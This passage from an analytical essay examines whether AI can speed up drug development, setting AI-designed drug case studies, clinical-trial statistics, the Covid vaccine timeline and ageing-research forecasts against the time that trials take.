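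He also argues that many computational models in biology need more data rather than better algorithms, and that new data are slow to produce. The results of the virtual-cell contests suggest the same. Even a perfect virtual cancer cell line would reproduce the ways in which the real cell line differs from a tumour in a patient.

The Century of Biology makes the best case for optimism. It agrees that trials are the main reason drugs cost so much, and cites a 2024 report for the US health department that attributes only 7% of out-of-pocket development costs to work before human trials. But it points out that new technology has already raised success rates. Drugs with genetic support are more likely to succeed, and biological medicines succeed about twice as often as small molecules. If AI had a similar effect, companies would pay for fewer failures, which matters much more than making the first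 7% cheaper.

This is a good argument that some discovery tools can help. It also fits Scannell's theory, because human genetics is a way of raising predictive validity. We don't yet know whether AI will do the same. The author suggests that AI might also make some treatments practical, such as cancer vaccines for which an algorithm selects targets from each patient's tumour. He invests in early-stage biotech companies and says he is making a case for doing so.

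OpenAI blames the slowdown partly on specialisation. As knowledge accumulates, researchers train for longer and in narrower fields, until they can hardly follow work in neighbouring fields. AI trained on many fields could connect them. The company says about 200,000 people a week use ChatGPT for professional work in the life sciences, three-quarters of them to search or compare the literature. This may well save them time, but it doesn't make experiments on mice better at predicting how patients will respond, and summaries of unreliable papers will also be unreliable.

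One of OpenAI's examples does involve highly valid evidence. A patient taking dupilumab for eczema accidentally ate wheat, which had made him ill for two decades, and had no reaction. His doctor's clinic then found seven more patients whose food allergies had improved on the drug. Before any of these cases were published, a colleague gave GPT-5 Pro an anonymised description of the first one, and it ranked dupilumab first among possible treatments. Doctors have long discovered new uses for drugs by noticing unexpected benefits in patients, which Scannell and Bosley consider an underrated source of new treatments. If AI helped doctors notice more of these benefits, it would increase the supply of highly valid evidence. But OpenAI chose the example itself, and one correct ranking doesn't show how often the model would be wrong.

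The paper recommends that governments open up medical data, give universities and national laboratories access to advanced AI, and make it easier to build data centres. OpenAI sells access to AI and needs data centres, so it would benefit from these policies whether or not they led to more drugs. The paper acknowledges that the gains from AI "will stall" unless the United States also expands its capacity for laboratory tests, manufacturing and clinical trials.

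Scannell goes further and says that the whole system has to change, including regulation, incentives and how companies organise research. He compares AI to electricity in American factories. Owners first replaced the central steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old belts and shafts, and productivity barely improved. The large gains came over the next 20 or 30 years, as owners rebuilt the factories around small motors at each workstation. He doesn't claim to know the equivalent for drug research. He also warns that if AI makes some steps cheaper while others remain bottlenecks, whoever controls the bottlenecks may make more money while overall returns change little.

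## AI-designed drugs and the time that clinical trials take

By October 2026, US regulators had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed with AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026) reports that researchers counted 129 such drugs in testing in March 2026, most of them in early trials. A drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, Phase 2 tests for the first signs of benefit, and Phase 3 measures the benefit in large groups.

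"AI-designed" has no agreed definition. A company may use AI to choose the target protein, to design a molecule that acts on it, to find a new use for an existing compound, or to decide which patients should get the drug. Roland looked at programmes in which the IQVIA Institute had verified the use of AI. The largest group used AI to design a molecule, usually against a known target. Fewer used it to find the target, and only a handful did both.

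Most drugs that fail in trials bind well to their targets. In Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*, Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company Insitro, compares a drug to a key made to fit a biological lock. AI is getting better at making keys, but most failed drugs were made for the wrong lock, meaning the wrong target.

### Four drugs and what happened to them

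| Drug | Disease | What computers did | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | Chose the target and designed the molecule | In Phase 3 until 2029 |
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Helped design the molecule, largely by simulating physics | Awaiting a US decision |
| REC-994 | Cerebral cavernous malformation | Found a new use for a known compound | Dropped after Phase 2 |
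| VRG50635 | ALS | Chose the target | Dropped after an early trial |

Rentosertib has the best claim to being called an AI-designed drug. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine, a company based in Hong Kong, used one set of programs to rank possible targets using gene activity and published research, and another to propose molecules that would block the chosen protein, TNIK. The company went from target to drug candidate in 18 months, which *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) compares with three to four years by traditional methods.

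In the Phase 2a trial, published in June 2025, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The researchers measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20 in the 17 patients on placebo. The other two doses, 30 milligrams once or twice a day, had no clear effect.

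That is encouraging, but the groups were small. The 95% confidence intervals were 11 to 186 millilitres for the highest dose and −116 to 76 for placebo. These intervals imply a difference of about 119 millilitres between the groups, with a 95% interval of roughly −11 to 249, so chance could still explain it. Several patients also stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

Insilico started treating patients in its Phase 3 trial in September 2026. According to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part*, the trial will treat 320 patients at 47 sites in China for 52 weeks each and run until the end of 2029. Insilico had chosen its drug candidate by early 2021, so testing will have taken nearly nine years even if everything goes well. The roughly two years saved in discovery therefore shorten the whole project by less than a fifth.

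Zasocitinib is closer to patients. It blocks TYK2, a protein involved in inflammation. Takeda bought the drug from Nimbus Therapeutics, which had designed it with software from Schrödinger, and reported in December 2025 that it had succeeded in two Phase 3 trials. A US decision is due in early 2027. Schrödinger's software combines machine learning with the kind of molecular dynamics described earlier. To compare two possible drugs, a program can gradually turn one into the other, atom by atom, once inside the protein and once in water. It then calculates

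difference in binding = energy of the change in the protein − energy of the change in water

If the binding free energies of two molecules differ by about 1.4 kilocalories per mole, one binds ten times as tightly as the other. Chemists can use calculated differences to rank many variants without making them all.

Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI-designed drug depends largely on which label is in fashion. Schrödinger's chief executive, Ramy Farid, said people hadn't heard about the drug because "we weren't calling it AI". Computers didn't find its target, TYK2. People with certain variants of the TYK2 gene have a lower risk of psoriasis, and another TYK2 drug, deucravacitinib, reached the market in 2022. Zasocitinib therefore supports the case for designing better molecules against a target already known to work.

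The drug REC-994 was a test of whether software could find treatments using images of cells. The scientists behind the company Recursion silenced a gene linked to cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain. They trained software to recognise how the altered cells looked under a microscope, then searched about 2,100 known compounds for ones that made the cells look healthy again. In September 2024 Recursion reported that the drug was safe in Phase 2 but that there was little evidence it worked, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). Longer follow-up didn't confirm early hints of shrinking lesions, and the company dropped the drug in May 2025. The drug had made the altered cells look healthy, so the mistake was probably to assume that it would therefore help patients.

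Verge Genomics tried to avoid that problem by starting with human tissue. It used machine learning on samples from people with ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, to choose a target for the drug VRG50635. Bilodeau (2026) notes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that the drug still failed to get past an early-stage trial. Tissue collected late in a disease or after death can show what has changed but not which change caused the damage. However, one failure in ALS is only weak evidence against the approach, because nearly every drug for ALS fails.

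AI played a different role in the most important recent Phase 3 success, an individualised cancer treatment called intismeran that Moderna and Merck are developing. An algorithm picks mutations in each patient's tumour, and the companies then make RNA that trains the immune system to attack cells with those mutations. They announced in 2026 that adding intismeran to Merck's drug Keytruda had delayed the return and spread of melanoma. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) describes this as decision-making for individual patients more than wholesale drug development. That is fair, but the treatment couldn't exist without cheap sequencing and software to choose among the mutations.

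### Success rates so far

Most drugs that enter human trials fail. A&O Shearman's *AI In Life Sciences* (2026) cites industry figures from the data company Citeline, with success rates of about 47% in Phase 1, 28% in Phase 2 and 55% in Phase 3. At these rates, 7.2% of drugs pass all three phases, and 6.7% reach the market because some fail at the final review.

The first systematic study of AI drugs, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), found that 80% to 90% succeeded in Phase 1. Only ten had finished Phase 2, and four of them succeeded. The researchers considered this 40% rate in line with the historical average. The investment data firm PitchBook also found a 40% success rate across ten trials, but compared it with an industry average of 29% and concluded that AI companies are ahead (BioSpace, *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success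 Rates Rise*).

In 2026 PYMNTS reported a Phase 2 rate of 45%, again compared with 29%, and described the clinical data as limited. The 45% figure may be an update of PitchBook's, but it is unclear where it comes from or how many drugs it covers.

| Analysis | Phase 1, AI drugs | Phase 2, AI drugs | Phase 2, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* | 80–90% | 40% | Similar |
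| PitchBook, in BioSpace | Above average | 40% | 29% |
| PYMNTS | Not given | 45% | 29% |
| Roland | 75% | On par | Similar small companies |

With four successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 74%, so AI drugs could be much worse or much better than average. If their true success rate were 45%, researchers would need about 67 completed Phase 2 programmes to have an 80% chance of showing that it differs from 29%.

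A larger sample wouldn't solve every problem. Drugs with quick trials finish first, so early averages leave out the slow ones. Companies that work on well-understood targets should do better than average with or without AI. A compound that people have already taken for another disease is likely to pass Phase 1 because its safety is partly known. "Success" often means only that the company started the next phase, which a small firm with one promising drug may do on weaker evidence than a large firm would accept.

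Roland's comparison is the most useful of the four because it measures AI-enabled programmes at small companies against other programmes at companies of the same type and size. The AI-enabled programmes had a substantial advantage in Phase 1 and none in Phase 2. If AI had merely helped weak drugs pass Phase 1, we would expect the AI-enabled programmes to do worse than average in Phase 2, and they didn't. The sample is small, and few of the drugs have reached the end of Phase 3.

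If the Phase 1 advantage is real and success rates in the later phases stay the same, raising the Phase 1 rate from 47% to 75% would increase overall success from 6.7% to 10.7%. Raising the Phase 2 rate to 45% instead would increase it to 10.8%. But a company would much rather have a drug fail in Phase 1, because if it fails later, the company has also paid for a Phase 2 trial.

Insilico's chief scientist, Ren Feng, told City News Service that AI-developed drugs haven't yet shown a higher success rate, mainly because too few have completed late-stage development. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery, calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". One of its writers argues in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) that, for most of the questions that determine whether a drug helps a patient, the available data are much poorer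 than the data AlphaFold was trained on.

### More candidates for the same trials

Large drug companies report faster discovery. Novartis told Reuters (in a report that Ya Libnan reprinted) that it now takes 18 months to two years to go from starting a project to having a drug candidate, down from three years. Novo Nordisk said it had cut the rounds of designing, making and testing molecules from about eight to three, and the length of each round from eight weeks to four. If the rounds run one after another, the total falls from about 64 weeks to 12. These are the companies' own figures, and they cover discovery, the part of the process in which computing has always helped most.

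Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor who helped compile the count of 129 AI-enabled drugs, expects the number to rise sharply in the next few years. But he doesn't think the drugs will be approved any faster, because human trials and regulation are bottlenecks. Bruce Booth, a venture capitalist who has long invested in computational drug discovery, went further in an October 2026 essay. According to *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026), Booth believes in AI for biology but expects the new abundance of drugs to worsen the industry's productivity problem. Pearlman compares Phase 2 to a slow toll booth, where a faster car reaches the queue sooner but doesn't get through the booth any faster.

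The candidates are also concentrated on a few targets. Booth counts more than 100 programmes worldwide against each of the eight most popular ones. Suppose each target has a 30% chance of being the right one for a disease. If companies run 100 programmes against 100 different targets, about 30 will have the right target. If they run all 100 against the same target, there is a 70% chance that every programme fails because the target is wrong. The programmes also compete for the same patients, and Roland gives slow enrolment as an important reason why trials became longer in 2025.

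Crowding has some benefits, because the first drug against a target is often not the best. Atorvastatin, the best-selling cholesterol drug, was the fifth statin on the US market, and zasocitinib may be a similar improvement on deucravacitinib. But a hundred attempts are far more than it takes to find the best version, and each additional team could have tested a new idea about the disease instead.

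Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis and sits on the board of the AI company Anthropic, has made a more moderate forecast than most technology executives. He thinks AI could cut average development time from 12 years to about eight within a decade, and he hopes the share of drugs that succeed in human trials will rise from 8% to 12%. In the earlier example of a 12-year project with four years of discovery, eliminating discovery time entirely would leave eight years. Reaching Narasimhan's figure in practice would therefore require shorter trials too.

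### The Covid-19 vaccine: three days to design, eleven months to authorise

The Covid-19 pandemic showed how long testing takes even when money is plentiful and the need is urgent. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus on 10 January 2020. Three days later, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on the sequence of their vaccine.

| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
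|---|---|---|
| Design | 10 to 13 January | 3 |
| Making the first doses and preparing the trial | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Human trials | 16 March to 30 November | 259 |
| Final regulatory review | 30 November to 18 December | 18 |

Designing Moderna's vaccine took less than 1% of the 343 days to authorisation, so an instant design would have saved less than a week. The trials took three-quarters of the time, even though the US government had committed nearly $1 billion to development and Moderna recruited about 30,000 volunteers for Phase 3 in under three months. The company also overlapped the trial phases and began large-scale production before it knew whether the vaccine worked.

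Biology limited how short the main trial could be. Volunteers had two injections 28 days apart, and the researchers only counted infections that began at least 14 days after the second, so nobody could contribute to the main result for the first six weeks. The researchers then had to wait for volunteers to fall ill. By the final analysis, 185 people in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group had caught Covid-19, so the vaccine prevented about 94% of cases. A severe wave of infections in the United States that autumn brought the result sooner.

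Regulators also wanted at least two months of safety data after the second dose for half of the participants, a wait that more computing couldn't have shortened.

The design was so quick because experimenters had already solved the hard problems. The coronavirus uses its spike protein to enter cells, and the spike changes shape in the process. A good vaccine has to present the earlier shape to the immune system. Vaccine researchers had learned how important this is from another virus, RSV. An RSV vaccine tested in the 1960s made the disease worse in many infants, and two died. In 2013 Jason McLellan, Barney Graham and their colleagues at the National Institutes of Health used a structure of the RSV protein to lock it in its earlier shape, which produced a far stronger immune response in animals.

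Graham, McLellan and others then determined the structure of the spike of a common cold coronavirus in 2016. In 2017 they reported that replacing two amino acids with proline, which is unusually stiff, stabilised the spike of the MERS coronavirus. In January 2020 they could make the same two changes to the new coronavirus's spike before anyone had determined its structure.

Delivering the design as RNA also relied on earlier laboratory work. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported in 2005 that a small chemical change to RNA prevents much of the inflammation it normally causes. Other researchers spent years developing the fatty particles that carry RNA into cells, and in 2018 regulators approved a drug that uses such particles. Knowing the genome of HIV has not led to a vaccine. Researchers have had far longer to work on that virus, but they still don't know how to produce reliable protection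 against it.

The vaccine was also easier to test than most new drugs, because Covid-19 was common and an infection shows up within days. Outcomes in most chronic diseases take much longer to observe.

### Whether better drugs would have shorter trials

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed whether clinical trials would hold back AI-driven medicine. Patel observed that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei suggested that trials will become much faster as AI designs better drugs, and might take one year.

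Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* replies that he confuses a drug's chance of success with the length of its trial. Better design can improve the chance of success, but the length depends on recruiting patients, satisfying regulators and waiting for results. Even a drug that is almost certain to work could still need a long trial to prove it.

There is a formula that can test both positions. Let HR, the hazard ratio, be the death rate among people who take the drug divided by the death rate among those who don't. If a trial has two groups of equal size, then

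deaths needed = 4(1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

The formula follows from how large a difference must be to stand out from chance. With d deaths in total, the statistical uncertainty in ln HR is about 2/√d. For an 80% chance of a result that is significant at the usual 5% level, ln HR has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times this uncertainty away from zero. Setting |ln HR| equal to 2.8 × 2/√d and solving for d gives the formula.

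A trial's ability to detect a drug's effect on survival depends on the number of deaths rather than the number of patients. Suppose 10,000 people take part, half of them get the drug, and 2% of the untreated half die each year. If the drug cuts the death rate by 20%, 100 untreated and 80 treated people die each year. At 180 deaths a year, reaching the required 630 takes 3.5 years.

| Reduction in death rate | HR | Deaths needed | Time with 10,000 people |
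|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 2,825 | More than 15 years |
| 20% | 0.8 | 630 | 3.5 years |
| 30% | 0.7 | 247 | 17 months |
| 50% | 0.5 | 65 | 5 months |

Asimov Press is right that confidence in a drug doesn't shorten its trial. Even if researchers are 99% sure that a drug cuts deaths by 20%, the trial still needs 630 deaths to demonstrate it. But Asimov Press's two variables aren't completely separate, because a drug can also be better by having a larger effect. If the drug halves the death rate, the trial takes an eighth as long. Amodei's one-year trial is therefore possible for drugs with very large effects.

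Some clinical trials have been short. The main trials of the new hepatitis C drugs treated most patients for 8 to 24 weeks and checked their blood 12 weeks later. But those drugs were exceptional: they cured nearly everyone, and their effect on the virus was visible almost at once.

Recruiting participants takes time, however well the drug works. If the 10,000 people join steadily over two years rather than all at once, the trial of a drug that cuts deaths by 20% takes 4.5 years from the first patient instead of 3.5. For a drug that cuts deaths by 50%, the trial takes about 16 months instead of five, and it would reach the required 65 deaths before about a third of the planned participants had joined. A company expecting such a large effect could plan a smaller trial, but then deaths would accumulate more slowly.

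A delay before the drug starts to work matters even more. Suppose a drug has no effect on deaths for the first year and halves the death rate after that. After five months, both groups would have had the same number of deaths on average. The difference would take about two years to detect, partly because the 200 deaths in the first year add noise but no information about the benefit. Many drugs for slow diseases probably behave like this.

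By the formula, a trial of a vaccine as effective as Moderna's would need only about four infections to show that the vaccine works at all. Moderna planned to wait for 151 infections, because nobody knew in advance how effective the vaccine would be and the regulator wanted proof of more than a minimal benefit. A trial also has to look for harm. If a side effect affects one person in 1,000, about 3,000 people have to take the drug for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If the side effect appears only after two years of treatment, a one-year trial won't find it, however many people take part.

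### The osteoporosis example

Asimov Press supports its argument with the example of osteoporosis, a disease that makes bones fragile and is most common in women after menopause. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it. Rats lose bone after scientists remove their ovaries, and drugs that prevent this loss usually work in women. Phase 3 trials of osteoporosis drugs succeed 84% of the time, compared with 58% for all diseases.

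Only two drug candidates for this disease are in late-stage development, despite the good odds. A Phase 3 trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people and lasts three to five years, because fractures are fairly rare and researchers have to wait for enough of them. It costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

This is strong evidence that a high success rate alone doesn't attract investment. But trial costs aren't the only explanation, because good osteoporosis drugs are already available as cheap generics, so a new one also faces the "better than the Beatles" problem. The formula shows how the two problems reinforce each other. Suppose 1% of untreated women in a trial break a hip each year. If a first drug prevents 40% of these fractures, a trial of 10,000 women can show that it works in about 18 months. If everyone in the next trial already gets that drug or something better, the yearly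 rate is 0.6%, and a trial of the same size would take nearly 12 years to show that a new drug cuts it by a further 20%.

Better treatment therefore makes the next improvement harder to measure. AI could overcome this by finding drugs that are much better than existing ones, but finding slightly better ones quickly would not help much.

### Measuring something sooner

A surrogate endpoint is a quick measurement, such as tumour size, that regulators accept in place of a slow outcome, such as survival. A good surrogate can shorten a trial more than a better drug can. In osteoporosis, researchers have combined data from more than 50 trials to persuade regulators that changes in hip bone density predict fractures. A trial that measures bone density can finish in about two years with far fewer people, because every participant contributes a measurement, not just the few who break a bone.

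Surrogates also affect which diseases companies work on. A 2015 study of cancer research, cited by Asimov Press, found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. US regulators accepted surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours. Other differences between the diseases may explain part of the gap. Still, a company's patent keeps running during a trial, so a shorter trial leaves more years of sales under patent.

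A drug can improve the measurement without helping the patient, as torcetrapib did with cholesterol. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predict sudden death. A US trial then tested two of the drugs against placebo in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

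Regulators therefore sometimes insist on evidence that a drug lengthens survival. In November 2026 the FDA rejected the lung cancer drug ivonescimab because its Phase 3 trial hadn't shown longer survival, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*. The drug had roughly halved the rate at which patients' cancers progressed or patients died. The death rate was 21% lower, but that difference could have been due to chance. By the formula, confirming an effect of that size takes about 560 deaths, and the trial had only 438 patients.

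AI can help with some measurements. Singh reports that in December 2025 the FDA qualified its first AI tool for use in drug trials, a program that helps pathologists score liver biopsies. More consistent scores reduce noise, so a trial needs fewer patients. If disagreement between pathologists accounts for 30% of the variation in a trial's results, eliminating it cuts the number of patients needed by about 30%. Finding a new surrogate is much harder, because an algorithm can learn which early changes predict survival only from trials that measured both.

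### Faster recruitment and review

Trials can be very fast without better drugs or surrogates, if they are simple and the outcome is common. In March 2020 Oxford researchers started RECOVERY, a trial of existing drugs for people in British hospitals with Covid-19. Doctors had little paperwork, and a computer assigned patients to treatments at random. Within three months the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths by about 17%. With groups as unequal in size as the trial's, it takes about 1,000 deaths to establish an effect that small. RECOVERY had nearly 1,600 in this comparison, because about a quarter of the patients receiving usual care died within 28 days.

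Few diseases kill so many people so quickly, but other trials could copy the simple procedures. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor, told Primack and Rychlewski that the largest costs are in Phases 2 and 3, where companies have to negotiate with hundreds of sites, enrol patients and monitor data. He fears that AI will mostly speed up easier tasks, such as statistics and writing documents for the FDA. Another investor, Robert Nelsen, wants regulatory reform and more biological data.

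Faster review by regulators would save little of the time it takes to develop a drug. An FDA programme of priority vouchers aimed to cut the final review of selected drugs from 10 to 12 months to one or two, which would save less than a year in a process that takes a decade or more. The programme may now be winding down, according to BioSpace. Roland found that gaps between one trial and the next also contributed to longer development times in 2025. Companies could shorten those gaps without weakening the evidence, and rules that let them move directly from one phase to the next within a single trial would do the same.

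Companies have started to use AI to avoid some trials. Sanofi told Reuters that it saved at least a year on lunsekimig, an experimental asthma drug, because an AI-enabled analysis let it skip a study to choose the dose. Skipping that study will be an expensive mistake if the dose turns out to be wrong. But only 10% of the 50 US industry executives Citi surveyed in June 2026 expected AI to have a meaningful effect on Phase 3 trials, the last and longest phase, according to Leung, in *AI adoption hits 72 percent in pharmaceutical R&D*.

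## Research on ageing: the slowest outcome to measure

A drug against ageing should make people live longer or stay healthy for longer, and in healthy adults either effect can take decades to observe. Forecasts for the field are nonetheless among the boldest in medicine. Many rely on an idea that the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey helped to popularise. In *Escape Velocity* (2004), he argued that the first treatments needn't be very good. If they gave people another 20 years, scientists could use that time to develop better ones, which would extend life further. "Longevity escape velocity" is the point where people's remaining life expectancy grows by at least a year every year.

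### Forecasts of much longer lives

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil wrote that the singularity, which he expected in 2045, would let people live as long as they wanted. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical book chapter, he claimed in 2009 that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of 40. He turned 76 in 2024, and that March he predicted escape velocity for 2029. By October 2025 he put it at "roughly 2032", according to MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025).

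In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an unrelated 2024 essay with the same title, Amodei suggested that AI might help double the human lifespan to 150. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes his reasoning that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so another doubling would be "on trend" if AI compressed the twenty-first century's progress into a few years. At Davos in January 2025, he said this might take five to ten years, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

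Some arithmetic shows how demanding these forecasts are. An adult's yearly risk of death doubles about every eight years of age, a pattern that the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825. Suppose medicine also reduces the risk at every age, at a steady yearly rate r. A year from now, a person's risk will be

new risk = old risk × e^(0.087 − r)

where 0.087 is ln 2 divided by 8. Escape velocity requires r to be at least 0.087, which means that death rates at every age fall by just over 8% a year. Someone whose risk then stayed at 1.5% a year would live another 67 years on average.

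Halving everyone's risk of death gives them the risk of people eight years younger, which adds about eight years to life expectancy. If death rates fall by a fraction r each year, life expectancy therefore rises by about r/0.087 years per year, or 0.23 when r is 2%. A group of mostly western European countries gained about that much each year between 1990 and 2011, but only about 0.15 years per year from 2011 to 2019, according to *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021*.

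At the faster of these rates, a century of progress would raise life expectancy from 80 to 103. Reaching 150 would take about 300 years. Amodei's trend is steeper because many of the twentieth century's gains came from saving children, as he acknowledges. US life expectancy at birth rose from 49.2 years in 1900 to 77.9 in 2007, according to *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011*, but the remaining life expectancy of 65-year-olds rose only from about 12 years to under 19. Rich countries can't repeat the gains from saving children, because so few children there still die.

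If AI compressed a century of even the slower kind of progress into ten years, life expectancy would rise by 2.3 years a year. That would exceed escape velocity for a decade, though it wouldn't double anyone's lifespan. The argument therefore depends less on the trend than on whether researchers could find and test treatments that fast.

### Olshansky's case for a limit

In 1990 the demographer Jay Olshansky and his colleagues predicted that gains in life expectancy would slow in the early twenty-first century, because medicine would not be able to postpone the remaining deaths for long. They tested this prediction in *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), using death rates from 1990 to 2019 in eight of the countries where people live longest, plus Hong Kong and the United States. They compared the rate at which life expectancy had risen with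 a gain of 0.3 years per calendar year, their definition of radical life extension, and measured how widely ages at death varied.

Gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990, and by the 2010s most of these populations were gaining well under 0.3 years annually. *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024) explains that average lifespans rose while the maximum did not, so deaths became concentrated in a narrower range of old ages. Olshansky's team concluded that at most 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100.

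*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) also forecasts slower gains in life expectancy for people born between 1939 and 2000 in high-income countries. More than half of the slowdown came from trends in deaths before the age of five.

Supporters of life extension reply that past trends can't predict treatments that don't exist yet. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* argues that medicine has so far treated the diseases of old age one by one, and that an industry aimed at ageing itself should do much better. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, argues that a fixed limit is unlikely because drugs, diets and genetic changes extend maximum lifespan in animals. Not all demographers see a fixed limit either. *Probabilistic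 forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections* finds it almost certain that somebody will break the record of 122 years this century, but gives only a 13% chance that anyone will reach 130.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Olshansky explicitly excludes from his conclusion the case in which scientists markedly slow biological ageing. His data are strong evidence against extending the old trend to 150, but they can't show whether a new kind of drug would work, which needs to be tested in experiments.

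### Testing drugs in mice

The most reliable tests come from the Interventions Testing Program, which the US National Institute on Aging has funded since the early 2000s. Three laboratories, in Maine, Michigan and Texas, give the same compound to mice at the same time and record when they die. The mice come from a cross of four inbred strains, so a result is less likely to depend on one strain's weaknesses. The programme uses enough mice to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in average lifespan, even if one laboratory's data are lost.

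| Compound | Change in males' median lifespan | Change in females' |
|---|---|---|
| Rapamycin, high dose | +23% | +26% |
| Acarbose | +22% | +5% |
| 17α-estradiol | +19% | None |
| Canagliflozin | +14% | None |
| Metformin | +7%, could be chance | None |
| Resveratrol | None | None |

Rapamycin, which doctors use to prevent the rejection of transplanted organs, produced the most striking result. In the first experiment, published in 2009, the laboratories started giving it to mice at 20 months old, roughly equivalent to age 60 in a person, and it still lengthened their lives. Most compounds have failed, including resveratrol, a substance in red wine. GlaxoSmithKline had paid $720 million in 2008 for a company developing drugs based on it.

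The mice live for two to three years, and a test takes even longer from proposal to publication. With enough money for mice, the programme could test a thousand compounds at once, but a team that uses each test's results to improve a compound gets only two or three attempts per decade. Faster computers don't shorten that cycle. Amodei similarly writes that ageing drugs need "a faster iteration loop", and he hopes that AI will supply better animal and cell models. Nobody knows how well a drug's effect on mouse lifespan predicts its effect on human lifespan, because no drug has been tested for both.

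### The trial that nobody has paid for

Regulation and the long wait for results are both obstacles to testing ageing treatments in people. Griffin (2026), in *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean*, notes that the FDA doesn't recognise ageing as a disease, so companies test their treatments on particular diseases with outcomes that the agency can judge. According to Asimov Press, the size and length of the trials needed to show an effect on ageing itself have deterred investors.

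Nir Barzilai, of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, and his colleagues designed a trial to get round this. In TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin), about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 without diabetes would take the diabetes drug metformin or a placebo for up to six years. The researchers would count deaths and each person's first new case of an age-related disease, such as heart attack, stroke, cancer or dementia.

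Counting deaths and new cases of the diseases together makes the trial feasible. By the formula for how many deaths a drug trial needs, showing a 20% reduction takes about 630 events. If 2% of the untreated people die each year, a trial with 3,000 participants would need nearly 12 years to reach that number through deaths alone. If 7% of the untreated people die or develop one of the diseases each year, the trial would need a little over three years.

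Barzilai's group discussed the plan with the FDA in 2015 and estimated that it would cost $30 million to $50 million, at most a tenth of the cost of a large osteoporosis trial. A decade later they were still looking for the money. Metformin is cheap and has no patent, so no company would profit from a good result.

The evidence for metformin has also weakened. A British study in 2014 found that diabetics who took it outlived similar people without diabetes, but Danish researchers repeated the comparison in 2022 and did not find this. The mouse results were poor too. TAME would still set a useful precedent by showing companies which outcomes a regulator accepts for a drug against ageing.

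### How an epigenetic clock works

Computing could help most by replacing the slow outcome with a quick one. The leading candidates are epigenetic clocks, which estimate age from DNA methylation. Cells attach small chemical tags, methyl groups, to their DNA at millions of places, and these tags help control which genes are active. At some places the tags become more common with age, and at others they become rarer. Steve Horvath, of the University of California, Los Angeles, published the best-known clock in 2013. Researchers build one as follows:

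1. They take blood or other tissue from thousands of people of known age. A chip measures the share of DNA copies that carry a tag at each of many sites, which gives a number m between 0 and 1 for each site. Horvath collected about 8,000 samples from 82 existing datasets and used 21,369 sites.
2. They assume that age is roughly a weighted sum of these numbers:

   predicted age = b₀ + b₁m₁ + b₂m₂ + …

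3. With more sites than people, many sets of weights would fit the data perfectly by coincidence. The program therefore looks for the weights that minimise

   Σ(age − predicted age)² + λ₁Σ|b| + λ₂Σb²

The last two terms penalise large weights, and the one with |b| pushes most weights to exactly zero. This left 353 sites in Horvath's clock.
4. They choose λ₁ and λ₂ by fitting the clock to part of the data and checking its errors on the rest.
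5. They test the finished clock on new samples. Horvath's had a median error of 3.6 years across many tissues.

If the clock estimates a 50-year-old's age as 56, researchers call the extra six years "age acceleration" and often interpret them as faster ageing. An ordinary computer can fit the clock, and collecting the samples took most of the work.

### Why a younger reading may not mean a longer life

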